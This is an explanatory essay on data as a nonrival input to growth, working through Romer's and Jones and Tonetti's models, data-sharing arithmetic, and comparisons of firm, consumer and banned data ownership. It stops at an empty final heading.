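# Data as a nonrival input to economic growth, and what it implies for AI

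## What makes data different from labour, capital and ideas?

Data is an input to production, alongside labour, capital and ideas. *Data and the Aggregate Economy* (Veldkamp and Chung, 2024), a survey of how economists model data, defines it as information that can be represented as a string of zeroes and ones, and concentrates on records generated by purchases, journeys and clicks. Firms use these records to forecast demand, aim advertisements and train artificial intelligence. Data interests growth economists mainly because it is nonrival, meaning that any number of firms or products can use the same records at once without using them up. Ideas are also nonrival, unlike labour and capital, and since the 1990s many economists have traced long-run growth to the nonrivalry of ideas, which raises the question of whether data could drive growth too.

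Several companies can use the same driving data at once. Uber planned to send out 500 Hyundai electric cars in 2026 with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) to collect data for several developers of self-driving cars, including Avride, Waymo and WeRide, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Uber to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric SUV with sensors*. All three companies could train their software on the same recording of a wet junction at night, whereas an accountant cannot give the same hour to three clients and a forklift can work in only one warehouse at a time. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2019) imagine capital that behaves like data, so that every car worker could use the whole industry's stock of machines at the same time.

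### Rivalry and excludability

The terms "rival" and "excludable" come from public finance, and Paul Romer made them central to growth theory. His *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) defines a good as rival if one firm's or person's use of it precludes another's, and nonrival if one use in no way limits another. Excludability is separate from rivalry, and a good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it through secrecy, encryption, contract or law.

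Most rival goods are also excludable. Romer's exception is a shopping-centre parking space, which only one driver can occupy but costs more to police than it is worth. Basic science is neither rival nor excludable. Computer code is nonrival, but encryption or a legal ban on copying can make it excludable. Goods that are both nonrival and excludable matter most for growth, because private firms have a reason to pay for something that the whole economy could reuse.

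Nonrivalry is an idealisation, since a design has to be stored on paper or disk and somebody has to copy it. Romer treats a design as nonrival because copying it costs almost nothing compared with producing the original. Data easily meets this standard, but a skill such as addition does not, because it costs as much to teach to a second person as to the first, and neither person can be in two places at once.

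The excludability of data is less settled. Jones and Tonetti note that a dataset can be sent at the press of a button, whereas an idea may take years of education to pass on. But an owner can encrypt data and monitor its use, while engineers who change jobs take ideas with them. Veldkamp and Chung also think that data leaks less than ideas do, and add that owners have no patent system for datasets and must rely on trade secrecy. Anyone can copy public web pages, so Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, regard data as only partly excludable. They observe, however, that website owners' restrictions on crawling (automated copying) and on AI use have made it effectively excludable.

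### Why doubling every input more than doubles output

Romer's argument from nonrivalry to growth starts with a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With one factory and 100 workers, it then makes 100,000 drives a year, with a total capacity of 2 million megabytes. (Romer's paper prints "2 trillion megabytes", a slip that doesn't affect the ratios.) To double production, the firm builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers, but reuses the same design. If it had instead spent 20,000 hours designing a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make, two factories and 200 workers would produce 6 million megabytes a year, three times the original figure from twice the inputs. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

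The same reasoning carries over to data. In the simplest version of Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm's output is

Y = D^η × L

where L is labour, D is data, and η, the data elasticity, is the percentage rise in output from one percent more data with other inputs fixed. Take η = 0.1 for illustration, and a firm with 100 workers and 1,024 hours of driving records. Since 1,024 to the power 0.1 is 2, the firm produces 200 units. With 200 workers and the same records it produces 400. With 200 workers and 2,048 hours of records it produces about 429. The extra 29 units are the increasing returns, and a larger η would make them larger.

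Those units are a problem for the standard model of a competitive market, in which firms take prices as given and pay each input its marginal product, the output that one more unit of it adds. In the first case above, one more worker adds 2 units, so 100 workers earn 200 units, which is all of the firm's output. Paying data by the same rule would take another 20 units, for a total of 220, but the firm has only 200 to pay out. More generally, Romer states that a firm with a productive nonrival input makes a loss if it sells at marginal cost and pays every input its marginal product.

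Growth theorists have dealt with the problem of paying for nonrival inputs in several ways. In 1956, Robert Solow treated technology as a free input. Kenneth Arrow treated it as an accidental by-product of investment. Romer dropped the assumption of price-taking and gave inventors some market power, so that they could sell above the cost of production and recover the cost of research from the margin. The problem arises again in markets for data. In the column *consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti report that their model has no equilibrium with a positive and finite amount of data sales if the data market is perfectly competitive. They instead assume a single intermediary and let the threat of entry keep its profits at zero.

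Data may need less protection than inventions. Veldkamp and Chung argue that a monopoly is necessary to reward the search for ideas, but that firms produce data as a by-product of trading and so need no extra incentive. This is persuasive for sales records and clicks, but it fits badly with data that companies spend money to obtain. Uber, for example, equips 500 cars to collect data, and Mercor pays experts to create training material for AI laboratories. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit Mercor with annual recurring revenue of $450 million.

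### What can sustain growth

Increasing returns matter because, in Solow's model, accumulating rival inputs alone cannot sustain growth in output per worker. Capital on its own has diminishing returns, meaning each additional machine per worker adds less output than the one before. If output per worker is the cube root of capital per worker, for example, eight times the machines yield only twice the output, but replacing worn-out machines costs eight times as much. Eventually replacement absorbs everything the economy saves, and output per worker stops rising. A country that saves more ends up richer but does not keep growing faster. Lasting growth in the model comes from technical progress, whose pace is taken as given.

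Ideas differ from capital because they are nonrival. As Jones (2019) explains in *Paul Romer*, one more computer makes one worker more productive, whereas the code for the first spreadsheet could help any number of workers. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person, and that stock can grow simply because more people add to it.

Two families of model build on this. In models of endogenous growth, long-run growth is an outcome of the economic system and not of outside forces, as Romer described it in *The Origins of Endogenous Growth* (1994). In his 1990 model, a constant number of researchers adds a constant percentage to the stock of ideas every year, so a policy that moves more people into research permanently raises the growth rate. The evidence goes against the assumption that constant research effort produces constant growth. Research effort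 has risen for decades while productivity growth has stayed roughly stable, and Jones cites estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the growth obtained per unit of research effort falls by about 5 percent a year. Jones also points out that the assumption is so strong that ideas would sustain growth even if they were rival.

In semi-endogenous growth models, new ideas become harder to find as the stock of ideas grows, so research effort has to keep increasing just to hold growth steady. In the long run, that effort can increase only as fast as population. In Jones's formulation, income per person therefore grows at the rate γn, where n is population growth and γ is the overall degree of increasing returns. This result depends on nonrivalry, because a larger population raises income per person only if everyone can use what its researchers discover.

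A policy can have a level effect, which is a one-off rise in income, or a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in income's growth rate. For nearly twenty years, income is higher under a reform that lifts it once by 10 percent than under one that raises annual growth from 2 to 2.5 percent. After fifty years, the second reform has put income 28 percent above its old path, and the gap is still widening. Research subsidies have growth effects in Romer's 1990 model but only level effects in semi-endogenous ones. Jones and Tonetti describe the productivity gains from sharing data as "level effects". In an earlier version of the work, Jones and Tonetti (2018) also held that sharing can speed up growth, even in a semi-endogenous model, by raising the economy's degree of increasing returns.

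### Data and ideas

Data and ideas are both nonrival, but Jones and Tonetti distinguish between them. They define information as all economic goods that a string of bits can represent completely. An idea is information that gives instructions for making something, and data is all other information. In their words, "an idea is a production function whereas data is a factor of production." A million labelled photographs or the hourly heart rates of a thousand people are useful, but they don't contain instructions for making anything.

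Self-driving cars illustrate how data turns into an idea. The data consists of sensor readings and what expert drivers did in response to them. Training uses this data to estimate the parameters of a large collection of nonlinear regressions, until the software predicts well what an expert would do next. The resulting program is an idea because it is a set of instructions. It may manage emergency braking after training on a little data, and bumper-to-bumper traffic after training on much more.

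Both the trained program and the data used to train it are nonrival. One program can run in a million cars, which is the nonrivalry Romer described. One set of recordings can also train the programs of many firms. Romer's model has no counterpart to this, because each design in it goes to a single producer.

Other economists model the role of data differently. In *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026), firms use data to forecast, and better forecasts let them choose better production methods. In *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (Cong, Xie and Zhang, 2021), research combines data with researchers' labour to create new varieties of goods. The choice of model greatly affects how much data can contribute to output. Data's contribution is limited in Farboodi and Veldkamp's basic model because a forecast error cannot fall below zero, whereas output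 in Jones and Tonetti's formula rises with data indefinitely, though ever more slowly.

Rivalry is only one of the respects in which the four inputs differ:

| | Labour | Capital | Ideas | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Rival | Rival | Nonrival | Nonrival |
| Excludability | High | High | Partial: patents and secrecy help, but workers carry ideas away | Potentially high through encryption, secrecy and contract; low for openly published material |
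| Origin | Population, education and training | Investment | Mostly deliberate research | Mostly a by-product of economic activity; some purpose-made |
| Depreciation | Skills die with the person | Machines wear out | Use does not wear them out, but better ideas can displace them | Use does not wear it out, but it goes stale as the world changes |
| Ownership | Workers; firms can only hire them | Firms and investors | Inventors while a patent lasts | Usually the collecting firm in the United States; consumers could own it instead |

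The supply of data depends on how the economy performs, because, as Cong and colleagues stress, consumption generates data and data in turn feeds growth. Many growth models, by contrast, take population, and therefore the supply of labour, as given. Privacy law can also change the supply of data quickly. Accountants write data off like software, over three years or roughly 30 percent a year. Farboodi and Veldkamp think a single depreciation rate is a mistake, since records of where consumers live stay useful far longer than records of orders on a stock exchange. In their model, the rate depends on how changeable the thing being forecast is.

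### Does data lose value when rivals have it?

Data can seem rival because its value to one firm may fall when another firm gets it. Waymo, for example, would presumably pay less for Uber's recordings if Avride and WeRide also had them. Farboodi and Veldkamp describe data as "at least partially" nonrival. In their model, a firm that sells data loses a fraction of the amount it sells. If the fraction is 0.2, a firm that has 100 records and sells 50 continues as though it had 90. They need this loss because otherwise every firm in their competitive market would sell all its data to every other firm. They suggest that it could represent lost market power, privacy rules or the expense of trading. If it represents lost market power, the seller still has all 100 records but can make less profit from them.

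*Data sales and data dilution* (Liu, Ma and Veldkamp, 2025) models that loss of profit directly. Two firms make an identical good and compete on price. Each unit costs 1 to make without data and, say, 0.80 with it. If only one firm has the data, it can charge just under 1, take the whole market and earn almost 0.20 a unit. If both have it, competition drives the price down to 0.80 and neither profits from the data. Both firms still produce at the lower cost, because one firm's use of the data doesn't make it less useful in the other's production. The gain goes to customers, who pay 0.80 instead of the 1 they paid before either firm had the data.

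The objection is therefore right about commercial value but wrong about rivalry in Romer's sense, which concerns what several users can technically do at once. The loss of commercial value still matters for growth, because a firm that expects to lose its advantage may refuse to share data that would lower costs everywhere. This loss does not occur in every market, and Liu and colleagues allow that in some settings data becomes more valuable as others acquire it. Actual contracts reflect both nonrivalry and the commercial value of exclusive access. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, who documented AI training deals from 2020 to 2025, found that most licences for large collections are non-exclusive, so owners can sell the same material to several buyers, and that exclusive licences cost more.

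A stronger challenge is that reuse can damage data as a technical resource. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this "practical rivalry" and list ageing, deliberate poisoning, leaked test questions and overuse. Overuse belongs on the list, but ageing does not, because records go stale whether or not anyone uses them. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson, Wright and colleagues, 2020) showed that false positives can accumulate when many researchers test hypotheses one after another on the same open dataset. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, twenty independent tests have a 64 percent chance of at least one. A related worry in machine learning is that developers will tune their methods to the quirks of a familiar dataset, although *OpenML* (2025), a review of a platform for sharing such datasets, reports no known documented case.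 The greater concern in the review is models that memorise public datasets, which then no longer serve as a fair test. These are real limits on reuse, but they apply to data used as evidence or as a test, and a thousand firms can still train on the same driving records without any of them learning less.

Data can also be nonrival but of no use to anyone else. A critic writing for the Center for Growth and Opportunity argues that Jones and Tonetti overlook how closely data fits the firm that collected it. When Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg of New York University asked engineers and executives what they could build from exported Facebook data, they said very little, because the data was too thin to recreate Facebook and too tailored to Facebook for most other purposes. In the bankruptcy of a Caesars Entertainment subsidiary, assessors valued the casino company's loyalty programme at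 nearly $1 billion, but an official report warned that another company would struggle to absorb it. Such data is still nonrival, but the gain from nonrivalry depends on how much one firm can learn from another's records. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, a firm that can learn nothing from other firms' data gives that data a weight of zero.

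## How does sharing data between firms raise output?

Jones and Tonetti's model gives other firms' data a positive weight. Sharing raises output in the model because each firm learns from other firms' customers as well as its own. Sharing also raises growth slightly for as long as the population grows, because the data available to each firm then expands with the whole economy.

### From sales to data and back

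Imagine an economy of N firms, all alike, each making its own version of a product, such as the self-driving cars of Tesla, Uber and Waymo. Firm i has L_i workers and D_i units of data, and produces

Y_i = D_i^η × L_i

In their 2018 draft, Jones and Tonetti picture each worker setting up her own factory with all of the firm's records to hand.

Each unit sold generates one unit of data as a by-product, much as each mile driven can improve later trips. (The model leaves out data that companies collect deliberately, as Waymo does by test-driving cars in artificial towns.) A firm can learn from its own customers and from those of other firms:

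D_i = αuY_i + (1 − α)sNY_i

Here u is the fraction of its own data that the firm uses, s is the fraction of other firms' data that it can use, and α is the weight on its own data. NY_i is the data that all the firms generate together. Every term contains Y_i, so the equation shortens to

D_i = R × Y_i, where R = αu + (1 − α)sN

R is the amount of usable data that a firm has for each unit it sells. Putting this into the production function gives Y_i = (R × Y_i)^η × L_i. Output is now on both sides, because more output means more data and more data means more output. Solving for Y_i gives

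Y_i = (R^η × L_i)^(1/(1 − η))

The exponent 1/(1 − η) is a multiplier that gives the total effect of this data feedback loop. If η is 0.06 and every firm hires 1 percent more workers, output first rises by 1 percent. The extra sales bring 1 percent more data, which raises output by another 0.06 percent, and the data from those sales adds a further 0.0036 percent. All the rounds together raise output by about 1.064 percent, which equals 1/(1 − 0.06) times the initial 1 percent. If η were 1 or more, the rounds would never shrink and output would be infinite.

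### Why the number of firms counts twice

Adding up the output of different firms requires an assumption about how consumers value different products. Jones and Tonetti use σ, the elasticity of substitution between goods. If one car's price rises by 1 percent relative to another's, its sales fall by σ percent relative to the other's, so a high σ means that the products are close substitutes. Total output, measured by its value to consumers, is

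Y = N^(σ/(σ − 1)) × Y_i

With σ = 4, the exponent is 4/3. If the number of firms doubles and each produces as much as before, total output rises to about 2.52 times its old level, and not just to twice that level, because consumers value variety. Dividing total output by the number of workers, N × L_i, and inserting the formula for Y_i gives output per person:

y = N^(1/(σ − 1)) × (R × L_i)^(η/(1 − η))

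The first N in this formula represents the gain from variety, which economists have understood since the 1970s. The N inside R is new. If firms share nothing, s is zero and R equals αu, however many firms there are. Tesla then learns only from its own drivers, even when another carmaker enters the market. If firms share data, each new carmaker adds its customers' records to the data Tesla can use, and the new carmaker can use Tesla's records too.

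If α is one half and every firm uses all its own data, R is 0.5 without sharing and 5.5 when ten firms share everything. Sharing therefore gives each firm eleven times as much data per unit sold. With η = 0.06, output per person is then about 17 percent higher than if the ten firms shared nothing. With a hundred firms, the gain is about 34 percent.

The value of σ also limits how important data can be. The price a firm can charge falls by 1/σ percent for each extra percent of output. This fall has to outweigh the increasing returns from data, or the firm would expand without limit. The model therefore works only if η is below 1/σ, which is 0.25 when σ is 4.

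### From output to growth

In the full model, setting up a new firm takes a fixed amount of labour. The number of firms therefore rises in proportion to population, and employment per firm stays constant. If population grows at rate n, so does N. When firms share data, R also ends up growing at rate n, because a firm's own data becomes negligible beside everyone else's. In the long run, income per person grows at

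g = [1/(σ − 1) + η/(1 − η)] × n

If a law bans data sales, R stays constant and the growth rate is only

g = [1/(σ − 1)] × n

The expression in square brackets is γ in Jones's formula for semi-endogenous growth. Banning data sales lowers γ, so it reduces the growth rate of output as well as its level.

In Jones and Tonetti's baseline, η is 0.06 and σ is 4, so the variety term is 0.333 and the data term is 0.064. With population growing by 2 percent a year, income per person grows by 0.79 percent a year under broad sharing and by 0.67 percent under a ban on sharing. Population doubles about every 35 years, and each doubling raises income per person by about 26 percent through variety and about 4.5 percent through data.

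These figures illustrate the model and do not forecast growth in any real economy. The 2 percent is a compromise between population growth of about 1 percent in advanced economies and growth of about 4 percent in research labour. The model's two growth rates are lower than those of advanced economies because it leaves out improvements to existing products.

The data term comes from sharing between firms, not from increasing returns inside each firm. To separate the two effects, Jones and Tonetti's online appendix changes the production function to D_i^η × L_i^(1 − η), so that doubling a firm's labour and data only doubles its output. The growth rate is unchanged. Increasing returns inside the firm don't raise long-run growth in the model because a larger economy has more firms, not larger ones.

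Sharing produces the growth effect only if each firm can use data from more firms as the economy grows. Suppose an economy has 40 firms and each can use the data of ten others. If the economy grows to 400 firms and the limit stays at ten, output per person is about 17 percent higher than without sharing at both sizes, which is a level effect. If each firm can instead use the data of a quarter of all firms, its outside sources increase from ten to a hundred. The gain then rises from about 17 to 34 percent and continues to rise as more firms enter.

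The growth effect therefore depends on whether each firm's data expands with the economy, which can happen without sharing. If the number of firms grew more slowly than population, firms would get larger and collect more data from their own customers. Jones and Tonetti point out that sharing gives the full scale effect whatever happens to firm size, but their formulas also imply that a ban on sharing would reduce growth less if firms were getting larger. For example, if the number of firms rose only with the square root of population, data would contribute half as much to growth under a ban as it does with sharing, whereas it would contribute nothing under a ban if firm size were constant. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption of constant firm size by citing evidence that the size distribution of American firms has been stable.

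### Where the value of η comes from

The baseline value of η rests on a guess about how much of GDP goes on data. When consumers own their data, the model implies that

data's share of GDP = [η/(1 − η)] × [(σ − 1)/σ]

The first bracket is data's contribution to output, including the feedback through sales. The second is below one because firms have market power, which keeps the price of data below its value to society. It equals 0.75 when σ = 4. Jones and Tonetti offer "a casual guess" that data accounts for no more than 5 percent of GDP, which gives η = 0.0625, and treat 10 percent as a firm upper bound, which gives η = 0.1176. They settle on 0.06 but also try 0.03 and 0.12, and they somewhat prefer 0.03 and 0.06 to 0.12.

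The growth formulas give the following results for the three values, with σ and population growth unchanged:

| η | Implied share of data in GDP | Growth with broad sharing | Growth if data sales are banned | Gain in income per person from data when the economy doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.3% | 0.73% a year | 0.67% a year | 2.2% |
| 0.06 | 4.8% | 0.79% a year | 0.67% a year | 4.5% |
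| 0.12 | 10.2% | 0.94% a year | 0.67% a year | 9.9% |

The effect on growth is small even at the upper bound, at just over a quarter of a percentage point a year. It is also almost proportional to the guess for data's share of GDP, so an error in that share causes a similar percentage error in the estimated effect. The share is hard to check because much of the data firms use is never sold and so has no market price. (In the model, when firms own data, the data they keep is valued at an imputed price.) Jones and Tonetti also looked at how error rates in image recognition fall with more data, but they had no way to convert error rates into productivity, so they use that evidence only to support the shape of their production function.

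### Do the returns to data ever run out?

In the formula D^η, more data always raises output. With η = 0.06, doubling a firm's data directly raises its output by about 4.2 percent, whether the firm goes from a hundred records to two hundred or from a billion to two billion.

Farboodi and Veldkamp model data as an aid to forecasting. They object that assuming data raises productivity directly misses the tension between increasing and diminishing returns, but they accept this simplification for Jones and Tonetti's purpose of weighing growth against privacy. Jones and Tonetti reply that they chose the formula because it is easy to work with, and that they "suspect" their level effects would remain if returns to data were bounded.

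The reply is plausible for level effects, but unproven. Suppose a firm with D records reaches D/(D + 100) of the highest possible productivity. A firm with 100 records is then at 50 percent of the maximum. If sharing raises its total to 1,000 records, it reaches 91 percent, and its output per worker rises by more than four-fifths. Another tenfold increase takes it to 99 percent but raises output per worker by only 9 percent, and any amount of data beyond that could add only 1 percent more. Sharing still produces a large level gain for firms that are short of data, but a small one for firms that already have plenty.

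The growth effect disappears in this example because it requires each doubling of the economy's data to raise productivity by the same percentage. With a ceiling, that percentage shrinks towards zero. The extra 0.13 percentage points of growth a year therefore depend on unbounded returns to data, but sharing can still produce a one-off gain without them.

### What if data lasts longer than one period?

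Jones and Tonetti also assume that data becomes worthless after the period in which firms collect and use it, so they don't have to track a stock of data over time. This assumption is clearly unrealistic for a map or a medical archive, but it probably matters little for long-run growth. If data instead lost a constant fraction of its usefulness every year, the stock would eventually grow at the same rate as the yearly flow, and the growth formula would be the same.

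If a period is a year and data loses 30 percent of its usefulness annually, about the rate accountants assume, the stock of data settles at about three times the yearly flow. With η = 0.06, the level of output is then about 7 percent higher than in the one-period model.

Cong and colleagues found a similar result in a different model, in which researchers use data to create new products. When they added trade in historical data, long-run growth rates did not change. They attribute the differences between their findings and Jones and Tonetti's to how research turns data into lasting knowledge, not to nonrivalry alone.

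The one-period assumption leaves out a difference between old and new firms. An established carmaker may have ten years of recordings that a new one lacks, but in the model both start every period with no data.

### Is every firm's data equally useful to every other?

The model assumes that all firms' data is equally useful to all other firms, and this assumption needs the most care. In slides from March 2020, Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that it makes the model a description of one sector, and the working paper suggests radiology or self-driving cars. Yet their numerical example has a workforce of about 100 million people and between 84,000 and 100,000 firms. If 100,000 firms shared all their data, the formula above would roughly double output per person, compared with a gain of 17 percent for ten firms. In their results, a ban on data sales leaves consumption at about half of its best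 attainable level, mainly because there are so many firms. An industry with a few dozen firms would gain much less from sharing.

*Is data nonrivalrous*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, argues that if Uber's and Waymo's data were of no use to Tesla, a term in the model would fall to zero and leave the function undefined. This is wrong, because R would fall to αu. Tesla would still learn from its own drivers, and the economy would grow at the same rate as under a ban on data sales. Sharing would then have no scale effect, however, as the paper claims.

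Between these extremes, the effect of sharing depends heavily on how a firm combines its own data with other firms' data. In the baseline model the two are perfect substitutes, so enough outside data can make up for its poor quality. Lowering the weight on outside data from 0.5 to 0.01 reduces output per person in a large data-sharing economy by about 22 percent but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. This is hard to believe, because it means that barely relevant records contribute as much to growth as highly relevant ones.

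The online appendix contains a version of the model in which outside data cannot simply replace a firm's own. It multiplies the two kinds of data, each raised to the power of its weight, and the data term in the growth formula becomes (1 − α) × η/(1 − η), where 1 − α is the weight on outside data. With equal weights, data's contribution to growth halves and income per person grows by 0.73 percent a year instead of 0.79. With a weight of 0.01 on outside data, the contribution almost disappears. This version is more realistic because it ties the growth effect to the relevance of other firms' data, but it implies that a firm with no outside data would produce nothing.

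The relevance of one firm's data to another depends largely on whether they serve the same customers. As *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) explains, firms that share a market face essentially the same prediction problems, so each firm's data bears directly on the others' decisions. But because these firms compete for the same customers, a firm can make better predictions after exchanging data and still lose market share if its competitors make better use of what they receive. The assumption of equal usefulness is most realistic for close competitors, which also have the most reason to keep their data to themselves.

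## Who should own data that many firms could use?

A carmaker could hand every competitor a copy of its driving records and still have all of them. Jones and Tonetti nevertheless expect it to hoard most of its data, because the more competitors know about an established firm, the more likely one of them is to displace it. Economists call the replacement of established firms by new ones creative destruction. In the model's baseline, a firm that sells a fraction s of its data loses its product to a newcomer with a yearly probability of

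0.2 × s²

A firm that sells all its data therefore runs a 20 percent risk each year and can expect to last five years. Selling half lowers the risk to 5 percent. Because s is squared, selling the first 10 percent of the data adds only 0.2 percentage points to the risk, while selling the last 10 percent adds 3.8 points. So the firm sells data until the revenue from selling a little more equals the added risk multiplied by the firm's value.

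When a firm is displaced, its shareholders lose everything, but society loses much less. As Jones and Tonetti point out in their column, the knowledge of how to make the product survives, and a new firm takes over production. In the model, society loses nothing. No workers sit idle during the changeover, and the prospect of taking over an existing product even attracts new firms. The model understates the harm, since real business failures destroy jobs and working teams. But even if displacement did some harm to society, the firm's interests would still conflict with society's, because a firm counts the loss of its own profits in full and ignores what the newcomer gains.

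### Four arrangements compared

The 2019 working paper compares firm ownership with three alternatives. In the first, consumers own the data about their purchases and can sell it through an intermediary. In the second, the government forbids firms to sell data to one another. The third is a benchmark in which a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker, chooses whatever is best for consumers.

The planner weighs output against privacy. One percent more sharing raises output per person by η/(1 − η) percent, which is 0.064 percent when η is 0.06. On the other side, Jones and Tonetti assume that sharing all of people's data with all firms would be as bad for them as losing 10 percent of their consumption, and that the harm rises with the square of s. They chose a high figure on purpose. In an experiment they cite, most of the MIT students surveyed gave away the email addresses of three close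 friends for a free pizza. With this assumption, one percent more sharing does as much harm as losing 0.20 × s² percent of consumption. (The 0.20 is the weight on privacy, and only happens to match the number in the displacement formula.) The planner stops where the gain equals the harm:

0.064 = 0.20 × s², so s = 0.56

Consumers who own their data make nearly the same choices as the planner, because they bear the loss of privacy themselves and don't care which firm survives. They sell 49 percent of their data, a little less than the planner would, because firms' market power holds the price of data at three-quarters of its value to society. Firms that own the data ignore privacy, so they use every record they collect, but they sell only 13 percent to other firms.

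| | Data shared with other firms | Own data that a firm uses | Consumption (planner = 100) | Growth per year | Yearly risk of displacement | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social planner | 56% | 56% | 100 | 0.79% | 6.4% | 1 |
| Consumers own data | 49% | 49% | 99 | 0.79% | 4.8% | 0.995 |
| Firms own data | 13% | 100% | 90 | 0.79% | 0.3% | 0.925 |
| Ban on data sales | 0% | 100% | 49 | 0.67% | 0% | 0.396 |

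The welfare column combines consumption, growth and privacy. A value of 0.925 means that firm ownership leaves people as badly off as if their consumption under the planner were cut by 7.5 percent. At the rates in the displacement column, an established firm can expect to last about 300 years if firms own the data, but only about 21 years if consumers do.

The published 2020 article appears to keep this pattern. Its online appendix gives the same formula for the planner's choice, and a summary by the American Economic Association (2020) puts firms' sales at 25 percent of what consumers would sell, close to the ratio of 13 to 49. Jones and Tonetti's slides of March 2020 report more sharing (66, 59, 16 and 0 percent) and larger losses, with welfare of 0.989, 0.892 and 0.343 for the three alternatives to the planner. The slides list η = 0.06 and σ = 4, but the planner's 66 percent and the growth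 rates fit η = 0.08 and σ = 5. The ranking is the same in both versions.

The case against firm ownership depends heavily on the 20 percent risk, which is assumed, not estimated. By the working paper's formula, firms would voluntarily sell the planner's 56 percent if selling everything raised the yearly risk by only about 1 percentage point. If the risk were even smaller, they would sell too much, because they ignore privacy. Jones and Tonetti tried a wide range of values for this risk and the weight on privacy. With η at 0.06, welfare was on average 5.5 percent higher under consumer ownership than under firm ownership. Firm ownership did better only where the fear of displacement was very weak and privacy concerns were very strong, and then by at most 0.2 percent.

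Those tests leave out the cost of collecting data. A company that pays for cameras and test drivers would presumably collect less if its customers could sell the recordings to its competitors. The slides list this weaker incentive as a drawback of forcing firms to share, and it applies to consumer ownership too.

### Why a ban looks so costly

Welfare of 0.396 under a ban is equivalent to permanently losing 60 percent of consumption, a very large loss for a privacy law to cause. On a logarithmic scale, the working paper splits the loss into 0.70 from lower consumption and 0.26 from slower growth, partly offset by a gain of 0.03 from better privacy.

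The 0.70 comes almost entirely from the number of firms. The formula for output per person includes usable data per unit sold, R, raised to the power 0.064. The planner's economy has about 100,000 firms, each sharing 56 percent of its data, and outside data has a weight of one half, so R is about 28,000. Under a ban, each firm has only its own data, also with a weight of one half, so R is 0.5. The ban leaves a firm with about 1/57,000 of the data it could otherwise use for each unit sold. Since 57,000 to the power 0.064 is about 2, consumption falls by about half. The two economies also differ in the number of products and the size of firms, but the effects of these differences nearly cancel out.

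The loss shrinks quickly with fewer firms. If fifty firms shared 56 percent of their data, banning this sharing would reduce output per person by about 19 percent. With ten firms, the reduction would be about 11 percent. The 60 percent figure therefore depends on the assumption that a carmaker, a hospital and a supermarket can all learn from each other's data.

The 0.26 for slower growth is also sensitive to the discount rate. A ban lowers growth by only 0.13 percentage points a year, but the model discounts the future at 2.5 percent a year while population grows at 2 percent. The net discount rate on the whole population's welfare is therefore only 0.5 percent, which gives small differences in the far future a large weight. At a net rate of 2 percent, the same growth gap would count for about 0.06.

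The number of firms matters less when comparing consumer ownership with firm ownership, because firms share some data under both. If consumers release 49 percent of the data and firms release 13 percent, that difference alone makes output per person lower under firm ownership. The gap is about 8 percent in an economy of 100,000 firms and about 5 percent in an industry of ten firms.

### Why bargaining does not make ownership irrelevant

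According to the Coase theorem, based on Ronald Coase's 1960 article on social cost, people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will reach the same efficient outcome whoever owns an asset at the start, because anyone who values it more can buy it. By this argument, if Tesla's recordings would be worth more to society with many firms using them, somebody should be able to pay Tesla enough to release them.

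Jones and Tonetti assume that such agreements fail on both sides. Firms that own data cannot commit themselves not to use or sell it, and consumers who own data cannot promise to sell it to only one firm. The second assumption matters more, because without it Tesla would offer its customers a discount in return for exclusive access. Each driver would accept a large enough discount, and most data would again be available to only one firm, as under firm ownership. The problem arises only because data is nonrival. The buyer of an apple needs no promise of exclusivity, because nobody else can eat the apple afterwards.

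The policy that does well in the simulation combines consumer ownership with an end to exclusive deals. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a law against exclusive contracts could end them, or that consumers' promises not to sell their data elsewhere may be impossible to enforce. The law would need active policing, since companies would have a strong incentive to write exclusivity into their terms of sale. The second possibility is doubtful wherever a company controls the only copy of the data, as a carmaker does with recordings that go straight from the car to its servers. Legal ownership of such data would be of little use to customers unless they could also get the data out.

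Firms could also get round the problem by merging. A single company can use all its divisions' records without helping a competitor, and in the model firms would like to combine into one that spans the whole economy. Two hospital groups that merged, for instance, could train a more accurate diagnostic program on both sets of scans, but the same knowledge could have spread without any loss of competition if they had been willing to sell their scans. The model gives competition authorities a reason to expect firms to merge to get data.

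*Privacy for Sale* (Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp, 2026) compares three regimes for a monopoly that sells a product to consumers and could then sell the record of the purchase to a third party, such as an advertiser. Under "data anarchy", the seller cannot credibly promise to keep a record private. Under a ban, it may not sell records. In a data market, the law enforces its promises, so it can offer a cheaper version of the product that permits data sales and a more expensive one that keeps the record private.

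Prices complicate the ranking. A seller that earns money from data has a reason to cut its price to attract more buyers, so banning data sales can make the product more expensive. Suppose data sales lead the seller to cut its price by $2, which exactly compensates a buyer who was barely willing to purchase for the loss of privacy. A keener buyer who values the lost privacy at $3 ends up $1 worse off, while one who values it at $1 ends up $1 better off. Whether data sales help consumers therefore depends on whether the people who most want the product also care most about privacy. It also depends on whether the price change brings in new buyers or drives some away.

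Without more information, any of the three regimes could be the best for all consumers. Dworczak and colleagues regard the data market as a robust but imperfect compromise, because no other regime would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off, counting the seller and third party. When some consumers do better under the market and others under the best alternative, the market favours those who value the product least. Their analysis supports consumer control less strongly than Jones and Tonetti's simulation does, but it doesn't rely on 100,000 firms learning from each other. Dworczak and colleagues' model has a single buyer of data, so it leaves out the gain from wide reuse. Jones and Tonetti assume a single representative consumer, so their model cannot show one group of consumers gaining at another's expense.

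Evidence on consumer control is sparse. Jones and Tonetti cite a study by Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, who found that privacy rules encouraged the spread of genetic testing when they let people control whether others passed on their genetic data. That fits the idea that control can increase the supply of data, though genetic data is far more sensitive than most of what shops and carmakers record.

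### When markets share enough data, or too much

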